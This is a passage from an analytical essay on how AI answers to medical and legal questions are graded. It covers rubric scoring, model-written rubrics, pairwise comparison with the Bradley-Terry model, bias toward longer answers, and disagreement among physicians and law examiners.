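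As a side effect, the rule can favor an erratic model over a steady one. If one model meets 10 criteria on each of two cases, and another meets 18 on the first and 2 on the second, both meet a third of the criteria, but the steady model scores 5% and the erratic one 21%. Many people would prefer the steady model for medical advice.

The threshold of 10 came from physicians' answers to 285 cases, which other physicians graded against the rubrics. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, or 34%. All 11 models met a larger share (39.6% to 52.1%), even though they were graded by GPT-5.1, which was stricter than the physicians. The physicians' median was 9, so at least half of their answers would have scored zero. A plausible explanation is that physicians write down what matters most for the patient, while 30 equally weighted criteria reward thoroughness. That seems more likely than all 11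 models practicing better medicine than these physicians.

### Yes-or-no questions, rating scales and point schemes

The main alternative to yes-or-no criteria is a rating scale, such as 1 to 5 for accuracy. *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models* (Metwally and McDuff, 2025) compares the two directly. A team at Google broke rating-scale questions about answers on diabetes, heart disease and obesity into many narrower yes-or-no questions. Raters agreed significantly more closely on the yes-or-no questions, as measured by the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC).

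The longer list took raters too much time, so the team kept only the questions relevant to each answer. Raters then took about half as long as they did with the rating scales. The gain in agreement remained whether medical experts or Google's Gemini model chose the questions, although Gemini's choices matched the experts' majority vote only 77% of the time.

The team also tested whether scores fall when answers get worse. For 141 people with conditions such as diabetes, they generated answers with and without the person's key health data, and an automated grader scored both. The yes-or-no scores were consistently lower for answers generated without the data, while the rating scales often showed no difference. Removing a particular lab value will lower the score on a question about that value, so I expect yes-or-no questions to have a smaller advantage in detecting faults of tone or judgment.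 Metwally and McDuff accept that rating scales are useful in some situations.

Nagl points out that coarser labels raise agreement partly by discarding information, which may account for part of the gain. For example, two clinicians who rate a reply 3 and 5 out of 5 may both answer yes when asked whether it is acceptable.

In CQA-Eval, Bologna and colleagues kept the rating scale and changed how much text the rater judges at once. Six physicians rated 300 answers, both as a whole and sentence by sentence, with three physicians per answer. Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for sentences, but agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to 0.32. Agreement on risk warnings rose from 0.24 to 0.43, but only to 0.27 when the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer.

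This is probably because a physician can check a factual claim within one sentence, but relevance depends on the rest of the answer, and no sentence shows that a warning is missing. A task-specific rubric can help with missing warnings. With a criterion such as "warns against ibuprofen in kidney disease", the rater knows which omission to look for. Bologna and colleagues suggest testing risk checklists for this purpose.

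Rating answers sentence by sentence also changed which ones scored highest. On whole answers, the physicians rated GPT-4's correctness at 0.92 and that of other physicians at 0.78. With sentence ratings, GPT-4 scored 0.98 and the physicians 0.99. The human answers were shorter, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters judging whole answers mistook brevity for error. Sentence ratings took almost twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer compared with 239, but rating three sentences instead of six gave similar results in about the same time as rating the whole answer.

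The closest experiment in law tested point schemes for exams, which state how much each part of the expected solution is worth. Nagl reports a study by Strecker and colleagues in which two groups, one with a scheme and one without, graded scripts from a German public-law mock exam on the usual scale of 0 to 18. Grades for the same script spread over 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it, a reduction of 44%. Some of the difference could come from the people in each group. A spread of almost three points is still large, and Nagl cites other work in which shared criteria alone did not make law marking consistent. Graders can read the same criterion differently, and some remain stricter than others.

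### Rubrics written by models

A language model can draft a rubric in seconds. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared such drafts with clinicians' rubrics on 823 clinical encounters, 736 of them real. The rubrics were used to evaluate Hyperscribe, a system that listens to a medical visit and updates the patient's chart.

For each encounter, two of the 20 participating clinicians wrote a rubric. Each clinician first compared three to five notes that Hyperscribe had produced, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote criteria, typically five. A language model scored both notes three times against the rubric. A rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. This is a strict test of whether a grader can reproduce the judgment of the rubric's author from the rubric alone. Only 3,060 of 5,797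 rubrics passed, and the study used 1,646 of them.

OpenAI's o3 model wrote one rubric per encounter from the same case material, with no such test. The researchers then ran seven versions of Hyperscribe, each producing 10 notes per encounter, and ranked the notes using each of the three rubrics. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

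| | Hyperscribe versions 1–4 | Hyperscribe versions 5–7 |
|---|---|---|
| Median note score | 83–84% | 94–95% |
| Tau, clinician against clinician | 0.47–0.57 | 0.38–0.43 |
| Tau, clinician against model | 0.34–0.44 | 0.42–0.46 |

With the later versions, the model's rubrics agreed with a clinician's about as well as two clinicians' rubrics agreed with each other. A clinician took about 18 minutes to write a rubric, which cost $29.50 at $100 an hour, while the model's rubric cost $0.02.

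Part of this convergence is a ceiling effect. At least a quarter of the later notes scored 100%, and any two rankings will differ more when most notes are nearly perfect, which explains why the clinicians' agreement fell. The model, o3, wrote each rubric only once, so only the notes changed. This contradicts Shah and colleagues' argument that the rubrics must also have improved because their agreement with clinicians rose slightly.

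Shared criteria may explain some of the rise. Every rubric, whoever wrote it, had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating the chart. If the later notes differed mainly on these two criteria, the rankings would move closer together even if the model had missed what mattered clinically. Shah and colleagues say their result concerns ranking and doesn't show clinical equivalence.

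Canvas Medical, which developed Hyperscribe, funded the clinicians' work and employs or contracts four of the nine authors. The other five served as clinician evaluators. The company's involvement is a reason to want an independent replication, though the team is open about the ceiling effect and plans to release the data.

Other comparisons are less favorable to models. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, in which human-written rubrics raised the accuracy of automated graders by 27% on average over model-written ones. In another test it covers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with simple generated rubrics. *RubricBench* (2026) helps explain such failures. It classes 18% of model-written criteria as least necessary, compared with 10% of human-written ones. For an impossible instruction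 to "handle all cases", the human-written rubric required the answer to admit that this can't be done, while the model-written one checked for particular software libraries.

These tests cover general tasks. For clinical rubrics, *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that model-written rubrics share little wording with human ones and miss clinically grounded criteria. Showing the model rubrics for similar questions brought its drafts closer to the human ones. Overlap with human rubrics is a weak measure of quality, though, because two good experts can write different rubrics for the same question. In law, Nagl concludes that generated rubrics have so far fallen short of expert ones, but notes that the model had no reference solution to work from in those comparisons.

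The type of task probably explains much of the conflict. Most of what belongs in a visit note is in the transcript, so a model can find the criteria by reading it. A rubric for legal or medical advice has to include things the user never mentioned, such as a deadline or a drug interaction. Expert authors should matter more for these rubrics, but the work also takes them longer. Each PLawBench item, including its rubric, took about three hours of expert time, while a clinician's rubric in the Hyperscribe study took 18 minutes.

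A sensible compromise is to have a model draft the criteria and an expert revise them. The expert must do more than proofread because, as Nagl explains, even a complete reference solution doesn't show which steps deserve points, which alternatives are equally good or which errors matter most. Nobody has yet shown that expert review closes the gap at an acceptable cost.

### Answers and errors the author did not foresee

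A good answer can lose points when its reasoning is something the rubric's author didn't anticipate. Suppose a law exam gives 4 points for deciding whether a contract exists and 6 for working out the damages if it does. A candidate who argues defensibly that there is no contract has no damages to work out, and so gets 4 points out of 10 for a sound answer. If the grader drops the second part, the candidate gets 4 out of 4, which is full marks without having to work out damages.

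Nagl, who analyzes a case with the same point values, recommends that the examiner set a rule for such paths in advance. Criteria should reward the argument rather than the result alone, and a grader should refer any unforeseen path to the examiner. If the candidate's first decision is wrong, the grader should judge whether later steps follow from it, so that one mistake doesn't count twice. Nagl found no study that tested an automated grader of legal answers on alternative solutions or follow-on errors.

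Serious errors can similarly go unpenalized if no criterion covers them. If the answer to the tenant also cited an invented statute, it would still score 0.45. The Hyperscribe rubrics have no negative weights, so an invented medication lowers a note's score only if it keeps the note from meeting some positive criterion.

Listing the error doesn't fully solve the problem. On a rubric with 100 positive points, an answer that earns all of them but commits a −10 error still scores 0.90, even though PRBench reserves that weight for errors that make an answer invalid or harmful. It would be safer to fail any answer with such an error, whatever its other points. Nagl reports that the German literature recommends defining these errors in advance, but that examiners disagree about which ones should fail a script. In a Polish exam study, a model given the official criteria awarded 85 to 90 points out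 of 100 to judgments that the examiners had failed.

Rubric writers could add a catch-all criterion, such as "contains no other serious error", but it would break the rule that criteria be self-contained, because only a grader with professional knowledge could apply it. Some qualities may not fit into criteria. Nagl mentions persuasiveness and the weighing of arguments. In JudgmentBench, lawyers recovered the intended order of answers far better by comparing them in pairs than by scoring them against rubrics.

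## Comparing answers in pairs instead of scoring them

In a pairwise comparison, an expert reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Yang and colleagues, in their paper on JudgmentBench, trace the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put a value on one thing alone. The expert also needs no list of criteria, so qualities that don't fit into a rubric can still count.

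### How choices become a ranking

A single choice only orders two answers. To rank a larger set from many choices, researchers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer i a strength θᵢ, and the probability that a rater prefers answer i to answer j is

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)).

Suppose 30 lawyers compare three draft letters, A, B and C, in every pair. A beats B by 20 to 10, B beats C by 20 to 10, and A beats C by 24 to 6. Strengths of 0.69 for A, 0 for B and −0.69 for C reproduce these results. Since exp(0.69) is about 2 and exp(0) is 1, A's chance of beating B is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%. Since exp(−0.69) is about 0.5, A's chance of beating C is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80%.

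Real choices rarely fit this neatly, so the software finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. The probabilities depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding 5 to all three would not change them. Analysts therefore usually fix the sum of the strengths at zero.

The model places all the answers on a single scale from worse to better, which can hide a real pattern. If answer A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each by 20 to 10, all three would get the same strength.

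### Comparisons and rubrics on the same legal tasks

To test whether comparing answers works better than scoring them, researchers need a correct ranking of the answers that comes from neither method. Yang and colleagues built one for JudgmentBench. They took 30 tasks, 16 transactional and 14 from litigation, from a private benchmark of the legal AI company Harvey, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality. They prompted it for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance.

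They kept the levels close so that the comparisons wouldn't be trivial. In a check, GPT-5.4 chose the excellent answer over the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one over the intermediate one in 67.

For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level. The lawyer either scored all three against Harvey's rubric or picked the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers switched methods from one task to the next. The 51 lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

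| | Comparisons | Rubric scores | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, judgments pooled by task | 0.908 | 0.150 | 0.758 (0.494 to 1.021) |
| Share of single judgments that favor the intended winner | 0.669 | 0.542 | 0.127 (0.067 to 0.186) |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes | – |

The rank correlation is 1 if a method puts the three levels in the intended order, −1 if it reverses them, and 0 on average for a random order. In the second row, a rubric judgment counts for the intended winner if a lawyer scored that answer higher, and a tie counts as half.

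The first gap is so large because pooling cancels out individual errors. Each pair of levels has about 17 comparisons per task. If each lawyer independently has a 67% chance of picking the intended winner, the majority of 17 will pick it 93% of the time. If that chance is 54%, the majority will pick it only 64% of the time. The actual results are close to these figures, even though the researchers averaged the rubric scores instead of taking a majority vote. Pooled comparisons put two levels in the intended order on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the pair, and pooled rubric scores did so on 53% to 60%.

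The 0.908 therefore describes a panel of about 17 lawyers. A single lawyer's choice departs from the intended order a third of the time, and two lawyers comparing the same levels on the same task favored the same level only 55.3% of the time, although they usually read different versions. Adding lawyers would improve the pooled order as long as their errors are random, but it would not correct an order that is wrong because the rubric rewards the wrong things.

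The time saved also depends on the number of answers per task. Three answers form three pairs, so both methods required three judgments per task, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of answers. At the median times, scoring six answers would take about 28 minutes and comparing all 15 pairs about 29 minutes. For 13 answers, one from each model in Legal Research Bench, scoring would take about an hour and comparing all 78 pairs about two and a half hours. The Bradley-Terry model can work with only some of the pairs, but then each answer's position is based on fewer judgments.

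### How much of the preference is about length

The longer answer was the intended winner in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a grader who always picked it would have easily beaten the lawyers. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones.

Yang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up in which 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answers stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of each intermediate answer, which was longer than the excellent one by about as much as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the intermediate one had 800, the new intermediate answer would have about 2,200. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

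To separate length from everything else, the researchers assume that being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. With L for the effect of length and Q for the rest,

0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. Length accounts for 0.133 of the original 0.203 advantage over chance, or about 66%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from roughly 44% to 94%. The same equations imply a win rate of 57% for answers of equal length, not far above the 54% for rubrics. But nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, and longer answers may have an advantage there too.

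A preference for longer answers may be justified, because a longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one omits. The rewritten answers probably gained some useful analysis along with the words. But if lawyers valued that analysis, they should have favored the longer answer more strongly when the gap in length was larger, and they didn't clearly do so. They picked the intended winner 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. This suggests that many of them responded to the length itself rather than the content of the extra text, though the evidence is weak because tasks with large gaps may differ in other ways.

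The most senior lawyers, those with at least 20 years of experience, picked the intended winners least often, in 55.7% of comparisons. Lawyers with four to seven years of experience picked them in 74.3%. The senior lawyers may have cared less about length, or "excellent" in the prompt may not match what a partner wants from a memo. There were only seven senior lawyers, so a few individuals could also account for the difference.

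### Rubrics that missed the difference

Legal experts wrote the rubrics for Harvey's benchmark before anyone generated answers at three levels. The rubrics mostly test whether an answer contains the expected points. When Yang and colleagues classified 84 criteria from five rubrics, 80% matched one of the six dimensions in the prompt, mostly completeness. An answer could therefore become more nuanced or decisive without scoring higher.

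About three-quarters of comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Even when an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent one earned more points on a criterion 14.1% of the time, the same 75.4% of the time, and fewer 10.5% of the time. The rubrics have between 2 and 26 criteria, and a rubric with only two reveals little about the difference between two competent answers.

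The study is therefore good evidence that these rubrics ranked these answers poorly, but much weaker evidence against rubrics in general. Nagl objects that the prompts moved all six dimensions together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they discuss, and that rubrics capture those differences. Yang and colleagues partly tested this objection by generating answers with mixed profiles, such as strong precision with weak nuance. In that experiment, which involved no lawyers, GPT-5.4 still favored the intended winner more often when comparing answers (58% of judgments) than when using the rubric (45%).

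Nagl also reviews a study by Cope and colleagues of 205 student scripts from four US law school exams, where rubrics did well. When GPT-5 used the professor's rubric, its grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93, and using the rubric to compare scripts in pairs brought no improvement. The students' scripts are more realistic than answers prompted to differ in quality, but using the professor's grades as the standard gives the professor's rubric an advantage. In each study, the choice of standard probably helped the method that did better.

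### Automated graders on the same tasks

Yang and colleagues had eight language models grade the same tasks both by scoring answers and by comparing them in pairs. All eight recovered the intended order better by comparing. The table shows, for five of the models, the share of single judgments that favored the intended winner.

| Grader | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
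| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.852 | 0.446 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored far higher than the lawyers, but always choosing the longer answer would have scored about 0.99, so we can't tell from these scores whether a model recognized better legal work or just longer text. How closely a model's ranking matches the lawyers' matters more for deciding whether it can replace them as graders. GPT-5.4's average rank correlation with the lawyers was 0.375 when it compared answers in pairs and 0.200 when it used the rubric. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini agreed with them more under both methods, at 0.611 and 0.242.

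Four of the five models fell below 0.5 with the rubric, meaning they scored the intended loser higher more often than not. The researchers traced GPT-5.4's problem to penalties. Its average positive points rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good and 10.3 for excellent ones, but its deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the excellent answers had the lowest total. Longer answers give a strict grader more to penalize. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 put the excellent level above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. The same change raised the lawyers' figure only from 57% to 63%, so developers should check an automated grader's penalties separately from the points it awards.

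### Comparing finished work in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used comparisons for a much larger OpenAI benchmark of professional work. The benchmark covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses, nurse practitioners, pharmacists and social workers, but no physicians or psychologists. For 220 of its 1,320 tasks, people with experience in the occupation compared a model's finished work with a human professional's, without labels showing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time.

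These comparisons took over an hour each on average, far longer than JudgmentBench's. Graders had to examine spreadsheets, slides and reference files, and they wrote detailed reasons for their choices. Each model needed nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work for one person, although graders could sometimes rank several pieces of work together.

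To measure agreement, the researchers coded a model win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and subtracted the difference between two graders' codes from 1. Agreement is therefore 0 when two graders choose opposite winners, and 0.5 when one chooses a winner and the other calls a tie. Agreement averaged 70.8% between experts and 65.7% between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5.

The five-point gap is limited evidence that the automated grader is nearly as good as another expert, because the agreement measure doesn't correct for chance and lopsided results push it up. GPT-4o won only 12.5% of its comparisons, and if we ignore ties, two graders choosing at random at that rate would agree 78% of the time. For GPT-5, which won 39%, they would agree 52% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, so the averages are less informative about close contests between strong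 ones. The averages also combine all the occupations, so they don't show how well the grader would do on legal or nursing work alone. OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

*GDPVAL*, the later conference version by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, repeats both agreement figures and mentions that the automated grader also receives an expert-written rubric. The grader therefore combines comparing and scoring.

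OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports newer win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead gives Elo ratings on a variant called GDPval-AA v2, with 1,748 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1,760 for Claude Fable 5. Elo ratings work like Bradley-Terry strengths on a different scale. On the usual Elo scale, a 12-point gap means that Fable 5 would win about 52% of comparisons. Its table has no rating for a human professional, so it shows which model is ahead but not whether either matches a qualified person. OpenAI's later announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

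### Reasons, pass marks and safety

If a lawyer prefers memo A to memo B without giving reasons, B's author can't tell whether the memo overlooked a legal deadline or was just badly organized. Nagl considers this lack of reasons a serious obstacle in exams, where German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grade. Evaluators can ask for written reasons, as OpenAI did, but comparisons then lose some of the speed that makes them attractive.

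Preferences don't set a pass mark either. The best of ten bad answers still comes first, and a good answer drops down the ranking when better ones join the set. Comparing every answer with a fixed example that only just passes is one solution. GDPval uses human work as a fixed reference, but that work is a professional's finished product, not a minimum standard. Nagl found no tests of fixed-example comparisons that also include a reason for each criterion.

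The lack of a safety threshold matters most in medicine and mental health. If two replies to a suicidal user both overlook a stated plan, a clinician who has to choose will still pick one as the winner. A loss is just as hard to interpret. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate GPT-5's losing work, and the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better. The comparisons had recorded all of these as the same loss, and finding the dangerous ones took a second round of expert grading. That round covered only the losses, so any dangerous work among GPT-5's wins would have gone unnoticed.

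## How much physicians and lawyers disagree

Two physicians who check the same HealthBench answer against the same criterion give different marks a little more than one time in five. Law graders mostly award points on a scale, so their disagreement appears as a gap between grades. In one German mock exam graded from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47 points. Some of the disagreement in both fields seems to come from information the graders weren't given, such as a fact missing from the patient's question or a rule for penalizing an omission.

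### What could explain the physicians' splits

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes of these splits, which affect 22.5% of HealthBench's cases, using physicians' marks on 34 criteria that HealthBench reuses across many answers. Their main model counts each mark as 1 (met) or 0 (not met) and divides the variation among the marks into three parts. Differences in how often physicians mark criteria as met account for 2.4% of the variation, and differences in how often each criterion is met account for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is variation that neither accounts for.

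They then tested whether features of the physicians, questions or criteria predict a split.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few unusual physicians | Remove the marks of seven outliers | Split rate falls by 0.06 percentage points |
| Marking outside one's specialty | Compare marks inside and outside it | No detectable effect (p = 0.40) |
| Specialty of the question | Compare 26 specialties | Small differences overall, but none of the 300 pairs differs significantly |
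| Evaluative wording in the criterion | Compare with factual and procedural wording | Slightly more splits (p = 0.005) |
| Theme and type of criterion | Add HealthBench's own labels to the model | Unexplained variation changes by 0.12% |
| Content of the question, answer and criterion | Predict splits from the full text | No better than guessing |

The specialty match is a weak test because Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked, so they could easily have missed a real effect. The effect of wording is statistically significant but small. Wording, criterion length and answer length together explain about 1.2% of the variation in splits. Three language models sorted the criteria by type of wording, and their classifications agreed only moderately.

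### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas go too far in treating the 81.8% as disagreement, because their model has no term for the individual case. They attribute it partly to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and partly to physicians being inconsistent. But suppose several physicians mark the same 100 answers on a single criterion, agree about every one, and pass 50. No physician is stricter than the others, and there is only one criterion, so the model would assign 100% of the variation to the remainder even though the physicians never disagreed.

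We can roughly separate disagreement from real differences between answers with two other figures in the paper, the 77% pass rate and the 22% of physician pairs that disagree. The paper doesn't make this calculation. If physicians marked at random at that pass rate, the expected disagreement would be

2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354,

and the chance-corrected agreement is therefore

1 − 0.220 / 0.354 = 0.38.

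This figure works like Krippendorff's alpha, and it is far below the 0.67 that Krippendorff requires even for tentative conclusions. It is low partly because the pass rate is high. With the same 22% disagreement and a 50% pass rate, it would be 0.56.

For met-or-not marks, the ratio 0.220 / 0.354 is also the share of the variation that comes from disagreement, about 62%. Differences in physicians' general strictness account for 2.4 points of that, which leaves about 60. The other 38% is variation that the physicians agree on. Differences between criteria account for 15.8 points of it, which leaves about 22 for real differences between answers. So roughly a quarter of the 81.8% comes from real differences between answers rather than disagreement. These shares are approximate because they combine a statistical model's output with simple rates.

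The paper's main practical point still holds. Replacing the strictest and most lenient physicians would hardly reduce the disagreement, because differences in strictness account for only about 4% of it (2.4 of 62 points).

The agreement of 0.38 between physicians looks fairly similar to the ICC of 0.43 between clinicians in MedHELM, another medical benchmark, although MedHELM's clinicians used rating scales. Borgohain and Mariathas compare the 0.43 with their 2.4%, but the 2.4% measures how much physicians differ in strictness rather than how closely they agree.

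### Middling answers and missing context

Two features predicted splits better. The first is the answer's quality, measured by its pass rate. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases with a pass rate above 94%, and on 38.5% of cases with a pass rate below 50%. Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a curve that falls at both ends, and concluded that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between.

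That is plausible, but it is partly true by construction, because the same marks determine both the quality score and the splits. Physicians can't be split on an answer they all pass, for example. An analysis designed to reduce this circularity still found an effect, but the share of variation explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%.

The second feature is missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of HealthBench's questions by the kind of uncertainty they contain. Uncertainty is reducible if more information would settle it, for instance when the user leaves out a symptom or words the question ambiguously, and irreducible if the medicine itself is unsettled.

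| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Split rate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | Reference |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82 to 1.25) |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13 to 3.06) |

The odds ratio is the odds of a split when information is missing (0.280 / 0.720 = 0.39) divided by the odds when there is no uncertainty (0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15). In a second set of labels, physicians also split more often when the question gave too little context (35.3% of cases) than when it gave enough (25.8%).

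Unsettled medical questions don't divide physicians, because the physicians are grading an answer, not treating the patient. If a user asks about a screening test with mixed evidence, two physicians who would advise their own patients differently can still agree that the answer should explain the uncertainty. But physicians can disagree about what a good answer does when a fact is missing. If a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's weight, one physician may accept general advice with a warning, while another thinks the model should have asked for the weight first.

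This result has two limitations. The three groups have a combined split rate of 19.2%, the same as the rate reported for HealthBench's hedging theme, which covers how models respond to uncertainty. The cases therefore probably all come from that theme, which has the lowest split rate of the seven. The analysis also reports no adjustment for which criterion the physicians were marking. If questions with missing information had criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the answer asks for the right details, the criteria could explain some of the gap.

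Nobody has added the missing facts to these questions and had physicians grade the new answers, so we don't know how much disagreement that would remove. Some of the questions are meant to test how a model handles missing information, and adding the facts would defeat that purpose. Clearer grading criteria seem better for those questions. For example, a criterion could specify whether general dosing advice is acceptable without the child's weight.

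Borgohain and Mariathas stress that missing information explains only 3.4% of the variation in splits, and conclude that most of the disagreement would remain even if nothing were missing. But a small share of the variation doesn't imply a small effect. About 94% of the cases have exactly two graders, so each of these either splits or doesn't. Even if we knew that one group of cases had a 13% chance of splitting and another a 28% chance, we would still predict individual cases badly. For the same reason, the large unexplained share isn't evidence of an important undiscovered cause.

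### Disagreement in ordinary medicine

Physicians also disagree when no AI is involved. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Elmore and colleagues in which pathologists interpreting breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% for atypia, where cells look abnormal but aren't cancerous. They also cite a review that puts disagreement between radiologists at about 30% to 40%. These are raw percentages from different tasks, so they can't be used to compare the difficulty of grading AI answers with that of reading a biopsy. But they suggest that HealthBench's split rate is not unusual for medicine. Disagreement over the biopsies was also concentrated in borderline cases, as it was in HealthBench.

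Some of this disagreement may be inconsistency within one person. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who read an atypia biopsy a second time repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. We can't expect two pathologists to agree much more often than that. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the 60 points above reflects lasting differences of opinion. Having physicians regrade a few hundred cases after several weeks would be an inexpensive way to find out.

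### Grades for the same law exam

The oldest study here is also the most favorable to the graders. Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, put the same one-hour question into contracts exams at 16 US law schools and sent 80 of the answers to the professors (17 by Nagl's count), who graded all of them on a five-point scale without a scoring guide. Klein and Hart called the single-professor ICC of 0.58 high agreement, whereas Nagl cites it as evidence that human graders disagree. Both readings are reasonable, because the professors' average grade is very stable but a student normally gets only one professor's grade.

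The stable average may have reflected more than legal skill. It correlated at 0.56 with answer length, 0.25 with handwriting quality, and 0.63 with the average grade from two laypeople.

*Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (Hufeld, 2024) reports an experiment in which 23 graders each marked ten of 15 real student scripts from a beginners' mock exam in administrative law in Munich, so every script received 15 or 16 grades. The graders had a model solution but no instructions on how to award points. One script received grades ranging from 4 to 14. The pass mark is 4, and eight of the 15 scripts received both passing and failing grades.

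The average range of 6.47 points partly reflects the number of graders, because the gap between the highest and lowest grades tends to widen as more people grade a script. The standard deviation doesn't grow in this way, and it averaged 1.85 points. If the grades follow a bell curve, two graders picked at random would differ by about 2.1 points on average, and the grades of three would span about 3.1.

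For *BenGER*, a benchmark of German case solutions, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers independently grade each of 45 solutions, written by people, by AI or by people using AI. The three grades spanned 5.2 points on average, which they consider in line with Hufeld's 6.47. But grades from just three of Hufeld's graders would have spanned only about 3.1 points, so BenGER's reviewers apparently disagreed more, even though they shared a rubric of ten general criteria. This may be partly because BenGER's tasks were harder than a beginners' exam.

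BenGER's ICC for a single reviewer is 0.63, according to Nagl's survey, slightly higher than the professors' 0.58. Graders can reach a respectable ICC despite large gaps between their grades if the answers differ enough in quality. Hufeld reports ICCs of 0.62, 0.86 and 0.50 for three sets of five scripts. The scripts' average grades ranged from 3 to 14 in the set with an ICC of 0.86, but only from 3.5 to 8.7 in the set with 0.50. The standard deviation between graders of the same script was similar in these two sets, at 1.8 and 2.0 points respectively.

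Strictness seems to matter more in these exams than on HealthBench. Two of Hufeld's graders marked the same ten scripts and averaged 8.4 and 4.7 points. By a rough calculation from his published grades, general strictness accounts for about 30% of the variation between grades of the same script, compared with about 4% of the disagreement on HealthBench. A likely reason is that a strict grader can take two points off every script on an 18-point scale, but has fewer ways to be strict when judging only whether a criterion is met.

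Hufeld warns against applying his results to the German state exam, which has more experienced graders. Agreement between legal graders varies a lot. Nagl's survey includes a weighted kappa of 0.49 among three experts on Swiss law exams and 0.91 between an instructor and assistants on a German public-law exam. On the yes-or-no criteria in Legal Research Bench, the kappa between two attorneys was 0.64.

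### When the grading rule is silent

Hufeld suggests testing whether a grading sheet would narrow the gaps. *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, the point-scheme experiment described earlier, which found smaller gaps with the scheme. The Thai bar study shows in more detail how disagreement arises when a rule leaves something open.

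In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, examiners graded five answers to each of three questions, using the official regulation and a model answer. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36 over all 15 answers. It was 0.75 for the ten answers to the two questions where the regulation was clear enough to apply, and −0.34 for the five answers to the third.

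Three of those five are the disputed answers mentioned earlier. Each reached the correct conclusion but didn't cite the section of the statute that decides the point. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 points with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 with good reasoning, but the regulation doesn't specify how to classify this omission. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2 points, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. All three examiners accepted the conclusion as correct but disagreed about how much the missing citation should lower the score.

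The values 0.36 and 0.75 come from different sets of answers. Nobody clarified the regulation and had the examiners grade again, so the study doesn't prove that a clearer rule would have produced agreement. The samples are also very small. The 95% interval for the 0.36 runs from −0.09 to 0.71, and one of the two clear questions had an alpha of only 0.55. Still, the explanation is convincing for the three disputed answers, because the regulation doesn't specify which of two ranges applies and the examiners' grades fall close to those ranges. A single sentence on missing citations would probably have settled most of the dispute.

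### Defensible alternatives and clinical uncertainty

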